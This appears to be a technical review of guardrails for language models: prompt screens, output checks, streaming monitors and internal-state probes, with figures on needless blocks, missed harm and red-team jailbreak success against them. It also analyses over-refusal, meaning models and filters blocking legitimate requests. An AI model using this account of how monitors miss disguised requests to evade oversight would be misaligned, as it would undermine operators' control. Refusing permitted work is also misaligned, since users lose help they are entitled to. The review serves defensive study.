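Giving the models a written description of the background reduced the average refusal rate for all 12. Telling them to work through the whole scene before answering also reduced refusals. GPT-Audio's refusal rate fell from 43% to 18%, which suggests that the models had often detected the relevant sounds but made little use of them.

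### Ordinary conversations

The WildChat results are closer to what an operator would see in practice, but *PGuard* does not explain how the researchers established that the messages were harmless. OpenAI's classifier flagged about 6% of users' messages in the full WildChat collection, so some of the guards' flags may be correct.

The same guards also classified the responses in WildChat, and all five flagged fewer responses than prompts. Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 13.0% of prompts but 3.9% of responses. If the prompts and responses came from the same conversations, at least 70% of the prompts it flagged led to responses that it did not flag. For the other guards, this minimum ranges from 30% for PolyGuard to 81% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Judging by the guards' own classifications of the responses, many of these blocks would have been unnecessary even if the prompts were harmful.

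In a service where harm is rare, most blocks would be needless even at the lowest rate in the WildChat column. If 0.5% of requests led to harmful output and the screen caught 80% of those, about 7% of blocks would be correct at the lowest rate and about 3% at the highest.

Companies have published few figures from live services. The 1.74% refusal rate of Anthropic's improved system isn't directly comparable with the rates above, because that system covers far fewer subjects than a general guard model and also checks outputs.

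### Harmful prompts that would have ended safely

A screen that classifies every prompt correctly can still block requests needlessly, since 87% of the harmful prompts in Microsoft's study got a harmless response. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) studied models that take both images and text, and found that 847 of 2,194 harmful prompts (39%) ended in a refusal or a cautious answer. Li and Zhan built a guard, OutGuard, to let those prompts through and block only the rest.

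OutGuard uses the model's hidden states, the numbers that each of its layers computes while it produces an answer. It works as follows:

1. Five AI judges grade the model's answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Grades of 3 and above count as harmful.
2. For each layer, a small classifier learns to predict this label from the hidden states. It also learns which tokens to give the most weight, because a harmful answer contains many innocent words.
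3. The researchers keep the classifiers that do well on a separate set of examples.
4. In use, those classifiers vote on each new answer, and OutGuard withholds it if most of them predict harm.

OutGuard is closer to an output check than to a prompt screen, because its formulas use the hidden states of the answer's own tokens. Li and Zhan, however, present it as a prediction made before the answer is complete.

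The researchers compared OutGuard with guards that use internal signals to judge the input. The table shows the results for LLaVA 1.6, an open model. LoD, one of these guards, appears twice because the researchers also retrained it with OutGuard's labels, which describe the output.

| Guard | Harmless outputs blocked | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless XSTest prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| QGuard | 100% | 0% | 100% |
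| HiddenDetector | 70.6% | 6.3% | 74.0% |
| LoD | 62.5% | 0.3% | 88.4% |
| LoD, retrained on output labels | 11.2% | 9.5% | 70.8% |
| OutGuard | 7.5% | 5.5% | 58.4% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the training labels. Retraining LoD closed more than 90% of the gap between its rate of needless blocks and OutGuard's, although the retrained LoD also missed more harmful outputs. Developers of ordinary prompt screens could probably avoid many needless blocks the same way, by training on what a particular model produces instead of on labels for the prompts. They would have to retrain for each new model.

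OutGuard did worse on unfamiliar data. It blocked 21% of harmless outputs from LLaVA on two datasets left out of its training. It also blocked 58% of XSTest's harmless prompts, to which the researchers had added AI-generated pictures. All its harmless training examples came from one collection of questions about images, which may explain why it blocked so many harmless questions that sounded suspicious.

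A guard that uses internal signals can also repeat the model's mistakes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives the example of a user who wanted synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Gemma 3 12B refused, and a monitor reading its internal state at the end of the prompt also flagged the request. Llama 3 8B answered, and the monitor didn't flag the request at that point. An operator therefore couldn't use this monitor to identify which of Gemma's refusals were mistaken.

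### Does more security mean more needless blocks?

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) argues that no filter can minimise missed harm without becoming less useful. The paper tested commercial filters, guard models and general-purpose models instructed to act as filters. The percentages below are calculated from the F1 scores it reports for two of its test sets, assuming one contains only harmless prompts and the other only attacks.

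| Filter | Harmless but suspicious prompts blocked | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 89% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 86% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 12% | 86% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 19% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to reason in steps | 30% | 97% |

Azure's filter blocked none of the harmless prompts, but it let nearly all of these attacks through. Bedrock's filter caught most attacks, but it also blocked about 94% of a different set of harmless prompts, which ask a chatbot to play a role. This may be because disguised requests also often include instructions to play a role.

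The results only partly support the argument that security and usefulness conflict. GPT-4o did better than Llama Guard, Bedrock and OpenAI's classifier on both measures, so an operator can sometimes improve both by switching filters. The conflict is clearer when an operator makes the same filter stricter. Gemini caught more attacks when asked to reason in steps, but it also blocked four times as many harmless prompts. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the other filters they tested. These products may have changed since 2025.

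Developers face the same trade-off during training. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes six rounds of adding training data and one change of training objective. Repeatedly, the guard either caught more disguised harmful requests but blocked more harmless ones in a similar style, or blocked fewer harmless requests but missed more harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found that few balanced these errors well. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models, for example, wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

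### Using the verdict as advice

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, propose using a screen to advise the model instead of blocking the prompts it flags. Their guard, GuardAdvisor, labels each prompt and writes a short explanation. If it flags a prompt, the system adds the explanation to the prompt before the model answers. In one of their examples, the advice steers the model towards romantic but non-explicit writing in response to a creative request that an ordinary screen would have blocked.

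GuardAdvisor correctly identified 95% of harmless prompts and 86% of harmful ones. If it blocked every prompt it flagged, it would block about one harmless prompt in 20. If its verdict were used only as advice, the same mistake might just give the user an unnecessary warning. The system increased response time by 2% to 3% when one request in 1,000 was harmful and by 8% to 10% when one in ten was.

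The advice also improved some answers. An AI judge preferred GPT-4o-mini's answers with advice in 63% of cases where the prompt contained typos or other noise, and its answers without advice in 34%. For requests that tested the model's honesty about its limits, the figures were 69% and 28%. But all these prompts were harmless. The main evidence for the claim that advice reduces needless refusals is a pair of worked examples, not a measured rate.

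This approach can fail because the model may ignore the advice. Huang and colleagues prove that, compared with a gate, advice adds at most β to the risk from a flagged prompt, where β is the chance that the model answers unsafely despite the warning. They argue that a clear explanation makes β very small, but they don't measure β. If β were 1%, 10,000 flagged requests could lead to up to 100 unsafe answers that a gate would have stopped. They show that forcing the model to refuse whenever the guard reports harm would remove the extra risk, but the advice would then work as a gate and the needless blocks would return.

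A warning may also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Yang and colleagues gave audio models a system instruction that stressed safety, most refused more of the harmless recordings, in some cases all of them. An operator would need to measure both unsafe answers and needless refusals while the warning is in use.

### When an error would be catastrophic

Needless blocks can be worth accepting if the harm they help prevent is bad enough. Suppose a share p of flagged prompts would end in harm. Blocking them all is better than passing them all if

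p × cost of a harmful output > (1 − p) × cost of a needless block

At a precision of 1%, only 1 in 100 blocked requests would have led to harmful output, so blocking is worthwhile if a harmful output is more than 99 times as bad as a needless block. Mild insults wouldn't meet that threshold, but instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon easily would.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that lowering one guard's threshold for blocking cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.6% to 3.2% but raised the share of harmless tasks blocked from 3.6% to 14.6%. The guards in the paper check AI agents' actions as well as their prompts, but prompt screening involves the same trade-off. If one task in 1,000 were an attack, the stricter setting would block about 670 more harmless tasks for each additional attack it stopped. Few people would accept that for an agent that books restaurants,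 though a bank might for an agent that can transfer money.

Counting needless blocks one run at a time can also understate the value of a screen. If a prompt has a 0.5% chance of producing a dangerous answer, 199 out of 200 blocks on it are needless. But someone who sends it 500 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, if the attempts are independent. For weapons, where one usable answer may be enough, an operator has reason to block the prompt every time.

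The case is weaker when a block could be catastrophic. A parent who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous may have just found a child with an empty bottle. If the screen misclassifies this as a question about poisoning someone, the family could lose time it needs to get help.

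## How early can a harmful output be predicted?

A classifier given the prompt and the first third of the response predicts harm almost as well as one given the whole response, and much better than one given only the prompt. An operator who waits for more of the response has more information but less time to act.

| Point of prediction | What it adds | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's words | The subject, the wording and any stated purpose | How this model tends to respond |
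| The model's internal state after processing the prompt | How this model represents the request, often including a leaning towards refusal | Which words it will pick on this run |
| The first few tokens | Whether this run has begun as a refusal or an answer | What the answer will contain |
| Part of the response | The content so far | Harm that comes later |
| The finished response | All of the content | What the reader will do with it |

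The first few tokens of a response can make harm much easier to predict. Suppose a prompt has a 40% chance of producing a harmful output. In 60% of runs the model opens with a refusal, which lowers the chance of harm to 2%, and in the other 40% it starts to answer, which raises the chance to 97%. The average across runs is still 40%, but the outcome of each run is nearly certain after those first tokens.

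In the earlier example of the best possible prompt screen, 2% of prompts had this 40% risk and the rest had a risk of 0.2%. That screen had a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%. A monitor that waited for the opening words, then stopped only the runs in which the model had begun to answer a risky prompt, would have a precision of 97% and a recall of 78%. Recall hardly changes because both methods miss the many harmful outputs that come from prompts that seemed nearly safe.

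*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested three open models by sending each the same disguised harmful request 100 times. The models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. In some of the models, a simple classifier could predict whether the model would comply, based on its internal state during the first ten tokens of its response. Since the prompt never changed, the differences between runs must have arisen after generation began.

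### The same classifiers with and without the response

Mishra and colleagues measured how much seeing the response helps a classifier judge whether it is harmful. They trained five classifiers on prompts and full responses from their seven-model corpus, labeled by whether each response was harmful. They then tested the classifiers on 6,998 other prompt-response pairs, once with the response and once without it.

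| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and response | Precision, prompt only | Precision, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.38 | 0.69 | 49% | 58% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (ProtectAI) | 0.44 | 0.68 | 47% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 46% | 61% |
| LAYA | 0.51 | 0.71 | 48% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.05 | 0.885 | 7% | 75% |

Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.04, so four of the classifiers got a lot of information from the prompt. But more than half of the responses they would have blocked based on the prompt were harmless.

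The experiment may understate what a prompt can predict, because Mishra and colleagues didn't train any classifier on prompts alone. A classifier trained only on prompts with responses may come to depend on the responses. Without the response, Llama Guard did little better than guessing, but LAYA scored 0.51 on the same prompts. So Llama Guard's low score can't be due to a lack of information in the prompts.

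Pooling seven models also made the prompt-only test harder. A classifier that receives only the prompt has to give all seven responses to it the same score, even though the models often failed on different prompts. A screen for a single model wouldn't have this problem.

Mishra and colleagues then gave the classifiers a growing share of each response. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their final AUPRC. Four of the five made most of their improvement with the first 10%. Every classifier except Llama Guard had already reached 55–72% of its final score with the prompt alone, so part of the 85–95% is due to the prompt. Llama Guard rose from 0.05 with the prompt alone to about 0.78 with 30% of the response.

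A live monitor can't identify the 30% point of a response because the final length isn't known in advance, so it would have to check at fixed intervals. Mishra and colleagues didn't run such a monitor, so their results don't show how many harmful responses it would stop or how much harmful text users would see before a response was stopped.

### What the model's internal state reveals

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and an operator with access to its internal state can use that to make a prediction. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, follow a signal of harm through the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Their method, HERALD, works as follows:

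1. Run prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, and record its hidden state at the last token of the prompt in every layer.
2. In each layer, find the direction that best separates the two groups.
3. For a new prompt, measure how closely the hidden state in each layer points in that direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.
4. Summarise the resulting curve in seven numbers, such as its final height, how steadily it rises and the layer where it first becomes high. A very small classifier uses these to label the prompt.

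For harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, the curve stayed near zero for roughly the first eight layers, then rose steadily to about 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts, it stayed flat or went up and down. The signal appeared around layer 7 for disguised requests but not until around layer 19 for social stereotypes. HERALD adds almost no computation, because the model has to process the prompt anyway.

With the open model OLMo2 7B, HERALD had an average F1 of 89.3 on eight test sets, compared with 87.8 for the best of four guard models. But all eight sets consist of labelled prompts, so the score doesn't measure how well HERALD predicts harmful output.

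Many studies of internal states have this limitation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also trains a classifier on Llama's final hidden state to predict whether the prompt is harmful. Such classifiers may not even recognise harmful prompts reliably. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), they were over 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. The paper concludes that they had learned superficial patterns.

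*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes separate directions in a model's internal state for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing the state along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their assessment of harm. A monitor could therefore correctly detect that a request is harmful and still predict poorly whether the model will comply.

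*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* compared 38 methods of detecting harmful requests with using the model's own refusals as the detector. Every method that did better than the refusals gave results linked to the model's decision about whether to refuse. Most of the extra requests that one of these methods flagged had received near-refusals, so blocking them would have prevented little harm.

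### Predicting from the first token

*ForeSight* tests its predictions against the model's output. Its classifier uses the hidden state just after the model generates its first token, and is trained on labels for the finished response. The method keeps only the most informative parts of the hidden state and averages those that behave alike. In one test, this reduced the classifier's input from 92,160 numbers to 648 and improved its score by about five points.

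Across five test sets, the method's F1 (averaged over harmful and harmless responses) was 64 to 79 for Llama 3.1 8B and 72 to 83 for Qwen3 8B. It did better than every other method in nine of the ten comparisons, including guard models given the first ten tokens of text. The Qwen results are less certain because on two of the test sets only nine of Qwen's responses were unanimously judged harmful, and these had to be split between training and testing.

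ForeSight also did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers trained it on one set and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was 42 to 59 for Llama and 59 to 72 for Qwen. Labelling every Qwen response harmless would have scored 44 to 50. Some of its false alarms were safe responses to sensitive prompts, which suggests that the hidden state after one token still reflects the prompt's subject more than how the model will respond.

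The paper reports lower accuracy when predicting from the state just before the first token, which supports the idea that starting to write adds information. But the researchers used a classifier trained on the later state and didn't retrain it for the earlier one. Like the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, this comparison may underestimate how well harmful output can be predicted from the prompt alone.

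The researchers also took 25 prompts to which Llama had responded harmfully and redrew the first token of each response, looking for one that ForeSight rated low-risk. They found one for 21 of the prompts, and 17 of the new responses were safe. They didn't compare this with redrawing the token at random, which might also have produced some safe responses.

### Monitors for streamed text

A streaming monitor checks a response while the model is still writing it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Judgment to Interference* that classifiers trained only on complete responses do this badly. One with 7 billion parameters had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) of 0.93 on complete responses, but only 0.79 when it judged each response repeatedly as the text grew.

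Li and colleagues built a dataset with a label for every word and trained a monitor to score each new token based on the prompt and the text so far. The monitor stops the response after a set number of harmful tokens. Its macro-F1 was above 0.95 in all three sizes they tested. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped them 18% of the way through. The monitor can't confirm that a response is harmless until the end, since harm could still appear in the last sentence.

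An operator can choose how many harmful tokens to allow. As Li and colleagues raised this limit from one to ten, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a low limit for a children's service and a higher one for customer support.

The prompts in this dataset were unusually informative. Of its 12,837 harmful responses, all but 160 followed harmful prompts. A screen that recognised every harmful prompt would have a macro-F1 of 0.78 before the model responded (calculated from the published counts). Its phi would be 0.64, several times as high as in most of the text studies described earlier, probably because many of the harmful responses came from an uncensored model. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) warns that a guard can score well on typical response datasets without reading the responses, because nearly every harmful response in them is harmful from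 the first token.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes another streaming monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team. The monitor labels the prompt once, then every token of the response. To find where harm begins in a training example, the team had several models continue the text from each point. They marked a token as the start of harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe and an AI judge also labeled the text so far unsafe.

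Qwen3Guard-Stream scored only about two points lower than the version that reads complete responses. In nearly 86% of 813 unsafe test responses, its first alarm came in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harm. Detection was harder when the output included the model's reasoning, which is long and informal. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of those cases.

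A monitor can also try to predict harm before it appears. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) give the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, but most continuations would. They sampled 16 continuations from each of many points in their training responses, scored them for harm with a guard model, and trained their monitor, StreamGuard, to predict the average score at each point. Its prediction estimates the same kind of probability as q(x), updated as the response grows.

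On the same 813 responses, StreamGuard raised an alarm by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream did so in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. In a separate test, the two flagged almost the same share of harmless responses (4.5% and 4.6%). Training StreamGuard to predict the worst continuation instead of the average increased its on-time alarms to 95.1% of cases, but also increased its false alarm rate to 6.8%.

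### Text already shown and harm that comes late

In a 500-token response, 18% is 90 tokens, so a user who sees each word as it is generated may read several sentences before the monitor stops the response. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that holds back each group of sentences until it has checked them. This reduces the user's exposure to harmful text but doesn't eliminate it, because the monitor can release an early passage and detect the harm only later.

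Holding text back also gives the operator a chance to replace it. The Qwen team combined its monitor with a system that holds back 40 tokens and, after an alarm, backs up and has the model retry up to five times. On a test of mostly harmful prompts, this raised the small model Qwen3-4B's share of safe responses from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries made users wait for about 70 extra tokens on average.

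Harm that appears late in a response is harder to study because test sets contain so little of it. In 91% of the 813 responses used to compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, the first sentence was already unsafe. The high on-time rates are therefore weak evidence of how well monitors handle a response that starts safely and becomes dangerous much later. Li and colleagues describe a response that first condemns poaching, then continues with "However" and offers a step-by-step guide. Their monitor detected the change, but one that stopped checking after the opening would have missed it.

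A monitor that reacts too soon may cut off a harmless response, such as a useful safety lesson. Responses about weapons, drugs or self-harm are often legitimate, and *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that the harmless and harmful versions use much the same vocabulary. But waiting for certainty may let dangerous instructions through. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that streaming monitors often block harmless text on sensitive subjects and do worse against disguised requests.

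### Retraining a screen on one model's outputs

An operator who wants to decide before generation can train the screen on whether the model's outputs were harmful, instead of on prompt labels. Such training greatly reduced needless blocks for one of the guards that were compared with OutGuard in the previous section. The results of Mishra and colleagues suggest a similar gain for text. From the prompt alone, WildGuard had a precision of 6% and a recall of 84% before their training, and 49% and 59% afterwards, so it made far fewer needless blocks but missed more harm. The training and test prompts came from the same four collections, so the gain might be smaller on other prompts.

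A screen trained on one model's outputs can lose much of this precision when the operator switches to another model. The table extends the earlier comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to all five of *ForeSight*'s prompt sets. As before, the hypothetical screen flags exactly the prompts for which all three AI judges considered Llama's response harmful.

| Prompt set | Harmful responses, Llama | Harmful responses, Qwen | Highest possible precision for Qwen |
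|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 256 | 9 | 4% |
| HarmEval | 159 | 9 | 6% |
| S-Eval | 239 | 52 | 22% |
| ToxicChat | 161 | 42 | 26% |
| WildJailbreak | 153 | 115 | 75% |

The true figures would be lower unless every prompt that made Qwen fail had also made Llama fail. Recall could fall too, because the new model may respond harmfully to prompts that the old one handled safely. The operator might not notice either change, since the screen would produce scores as before.

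Monitors that use internal states can't simply be moved to a new model because, according to Kavumba and colleagues, they depend on the design and version of the model they were built for. A monitor that reads only text can be attached to any model, but its forecasts may still depend on which models wrote the continuations in its training data. StreamGuard was on time in 93.8% of cases when one small Llama model wrote all the continuations, but in 85.9% when a small Qwen model wrote them.

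Retraining a screen for a safer model also takes more data. In Mishra and colleagues' corpus, the safest of the seven models responded harmfully to 1.5% of prompts. At that rate, collecting 1,000 harmful examples would take about 67,000 responses, even with prompts as risky as theirs.

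## What does checking the output add, and where does it fail?

An output check can catch harm that isn't evident from the prompt, and it can allow a safe answer to a harmful prompt. But responses are harder to judge than prompts. When Hu and colleagues had two AI graders label the prompt and the response in each of their 1,250 pairs, the graders' F1 scores were 0.81 to 0.87 on prompts and 0.31 to 0.35 on responses.

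### What the output reveals

An output check examines the response itself, so it applies whether the harm came from the user, the model's training data or a web page. Microsoft offers filters for content that a model may add, including personal information, protected text and claims that the source material doesn't support.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* gives an example where a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The prompt filter rates the request safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The model starts to answer before a filter for protected text stops the response. An operator could screen for requests for lyrics, but the screen couldn't predict whether the model would reproduce the song or only describe it.

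The output also shows whether the model refused. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a perfect output check would have passed the 745 harmless responses to harmful prompts, whereas a perfect prompt screen would have blocked them all. But the model's own refusals are ordinary text, without the code that marks a block, so software has to recognise them from the wording.

Some AI judges wrongly flag safe responses. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for audio models, reports a human check of an AI judge's labels on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give answers of this kind, so an output check with the same fault would withhold some of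 the model's most useful safe responses.

### The same graders on prompts and responses

Hu and colleagues based grading instructions on Microsoft's public definitions of its four harm categories and gave them to GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model rated the severity of every text in every category. That produced 5,000 decisions about prompts and 5,000 about responses, which the researchers compared with the human labels.

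GPT-5 and DeepSeek were both more accurate at grading responses than prompts, but only because harmful responses were so rare. People marked harm in 17.1% of prompt decisions and 2.9% of response decisions. A grader that called every response harmless would have been right 97.1% of the time, compared with 93.4% for GPT-5 and 96.2% for DeepSeek.

A grader can't get a high F1 by ignoring rare harm, but F1, like precision, falls as harm becomes rarer. The third row of the table estimates this effect by assuming that each grader has the same recall and false positive rate on responses as on prompts. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

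| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, prompts and responses | 92% and 48% | 86% and 32% |
| False positive rate, prompts and responses | 4.1% and 4.8% | 5.3% and 1.5% |
| Expected F1 on responses if only rarity had changed | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| F1 on prompts | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Actual F1 on responses | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Rarity alone would therefore have caused more than half of the drop in F1 for both graders. The rest came mainly from lower recall, since GPT-5's false positive rate hardly changed and DeepSeek's fell. Both graders missed more than half of the harm in responses.

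Harm in the responses was also milder, which may explain part of the lost recall. Of the harmful labels for responses, 68% were at the lowest level above safe, compared with 28% for prompts. But a higher threshold wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. GPT-5 gave about 110 responses a medium rating for violence, and the human annotators agreed with only nine of them.

Hu and colleagues then examined all 329 of GPT-5's errors on responses. Two AI models sorted the errors by likely cause and agreed on 81% of them. A third model classified the rest.

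- Educational or explanatory framing accounted for 47.1%. It misled the grader in both directions, with 89 false alarms and 63 of the 76 missed harms.
- Alarming words accounted for 43.5%, all of them false alarms. These responses were safe but mentioned something related to harm, for example in a refusal or in support for someone in a crisis.

The response about the thumbscrew, for example, reads like an encyclopaedia entry but counted as violent because of its detail. A grader has to learn how much detail the policy allows and can't rely on tone or vocabulary.

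Half of the false alarms concerned violence, while sexual content accounted for the most missed harms (34 of the 76). Length doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The typical response was ten times as long as the typical prompt, but the AI models didn't attribute any of the errors mainly to a harmful passage getting lost in a long, safe response. Giving the graders a few labelled examples from the study didn't help much, and F1 on responses stayed between 0.30 and 0.35.

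### Training, and attacks on the judge

These graders had only written instructions and a few examples. A classifier trained on many labelled responses can do far better, even when harm is rare. In the test set that Mishra and colleagues used, 3.56% of responses were harmful, close to the share in Microsoft's data. Llama Guard 3, given both the prompt and the response, had an F1 of 0.25 before they trained it on their labels and 0.81 afterwards. Their rule may have been easier to learn than a severity scale, because it depended only on whether the response complied with a malicious intent.

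Guard models also score well on public sets of labelled responses. *GLiGuard* reports an average macro-F1 of 0.83 on four of them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.77 for a guard that outputs only a label, slightly higher than for a larger guard that reasons before labelling. Scores in service are likely to differ, because harmful responses in ordinary traffic are probably rarer and less blatant than those in the test sets.

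Attacks can make responses harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3, on responses that open models gave to harmful requests, some of them disguised. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across types of attack.

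The paper's test was unusually hard because people labelled only responses that another AI judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that almost any output check would correctly let through. The result is a good reason to distrust an automated judge's verdict on a borderline response, but not to conclude that output checks are useless against attackers. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the output check stopped three-quarters of the successful attempts that had got past the prompt screen.

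### Judging the prompt and response together

Some responses have no clear meaning without the prompt. "Yes, you can take those together" is good advice about some medicines and could kill someone who asked about others. An output check that reads only the response can't distinguish the two cases.

Attackers exploited similar gaps in Anthropic's older design, which had a prompt screen and a separate output check. Cunningham and colleagues found that some disguised requests led to responses that looked harmless without the prompt. Other requests became recognisable only after the model had started to respond. They replaced the prompt screen with an exchange classifier, which works as follows:

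1. Before the model responds, the classifier judges the prompt alone and can block it, like an ordinary screen.
2. As the model writes, the classifier reads the new text in small batches and judges it together with the prompt and the earlier part of the response.
3. The service stores the results of its computation on the earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each batch.
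4. If the classifier's score passes the threshold at any point, the service stops the response.

The researchers had trained the classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to judge prompts, and found that it also worked well on exchanges, with no special training for them. In their comparison it replaced the separate output check, although an operator could keep both.

With both designs set to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, paid attackers found high-risk disguises less than half as often against the exchange classifier (2 in 226,000 queries) as against the older design (13 in 695,000). A disguise counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. Only one of the two that beat the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. Disguises that worked on all eight against the older design took an average of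 27 hours.

With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. At the older design's rate, attackers would have found about four high-risk disguises in 226,000 queries. The exchange classifier was larger than the older output check, so its size may have helped as much as its access to the prompt. The two designs also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the results much.

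Later versions strengthen the evidence. The table compares the older design with three systems that judge whole exchanges.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk disguises found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt screen and output check | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
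| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers found 8 high-risk disguises in 993,000 queries to the three exchange-based systems combined. That is still less than half the older rate, and the difference is harder to attribute to chance. But Anthropic had changed some of the questions and rewards by then, so the conditions weren't identical.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the older design. An updated classifier and more efficient software cut that requirement to about a third, and Cunningham and colleagues reduced it further by running the classifier only on exchanges that a lighter check had flagged. In the system that needs the least computation, a probe uses Claude's internal state to monitor every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score for those exchanges combines the scores from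 both. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe also averages its score over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word is less likely to stop a harmless response.

Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the refusal rate was 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. This rate includes both correct and needless blocks.

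The low rates of successful attack also depend on who was attacking. No participant in the paid programme found a disguise that worked on all eight questions against the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding software could let harmful requests through, however good the classifier was.

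### The cost of waiting for the output

An operator who withholds a finished response has already paid to generate it. Mishra and colleagues treat this as a major drawback of checking complete responses, but the waste is small when few requests are harmful. In the earlier example, the prompt screen blocked 2,390 of 100,000 requests, so replacing it with an output check would mean generating about 2.4% more responses.

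Checking every response may take more computation than checking every prompt. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the median prompt had 21 tokens and the median response had 221, so an output check would have had about ten times as much text to process. For agents, the prompt check can have more to process, because agents often read far more than they write. Hu and colleagues cite a ratio of 100 input tokens to one output token for the agent Manus.

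Customers may also have to pay for text they can't use. Microsoft charges for the tokens that a model generates before a filter stops it. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic does the same when a classifier stops a response partway through, and tells developers to discard the incomplete text. Developers can have another Claude model take over. If the service was streaming the response, the second model continues from the text already sent. Otherwise, it starts again.

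The delay depends on how much of the response the operator holds back. Microsoft calculates the time to a complete response as the time to the first token plus the time per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose the first token takes half a second and each token adds 20 milliseconds. If a 221-token response is streamed, the user starts reading after half a second. If the operator checks the complete response first, the user sees nothing for about five seconds. A prompt screen adds much less delay because models process prompt tokens far faster than they generate new ones.

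Streaming the response removes most of this delay but may expose the user to harmful text. By default, Microsoft's service holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. With the asynchronous filter, the service releases text immediately and checks it afterwards, and Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation. Half of the responses in the study by Hu and colleagues were no longer than that, so a user could receive a whole response of typical length before the warning arrived.

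Microsoft recommends that applications using the asynchronous filter remove harmful text they have already displayed. Removal may be enough for an insult, but it won't help if the user has already copied dangerous instructions. Microsoft suggests the default setting for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the faster asynchronous filter for uses such as internal programming tools.

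### Harms that both checks miss

A prompt screen and an output check can both miss a harmful response if they lack the knowledge to recognise the harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. A response with the wrong dose of a medicine can look just like one with the right dose, so an output check would need reliable medical information to catch the error.

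Adding more checks of the same kind may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. Checks that use different information can work better together. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier shared fewer errors than two separate classifiers did, and that the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

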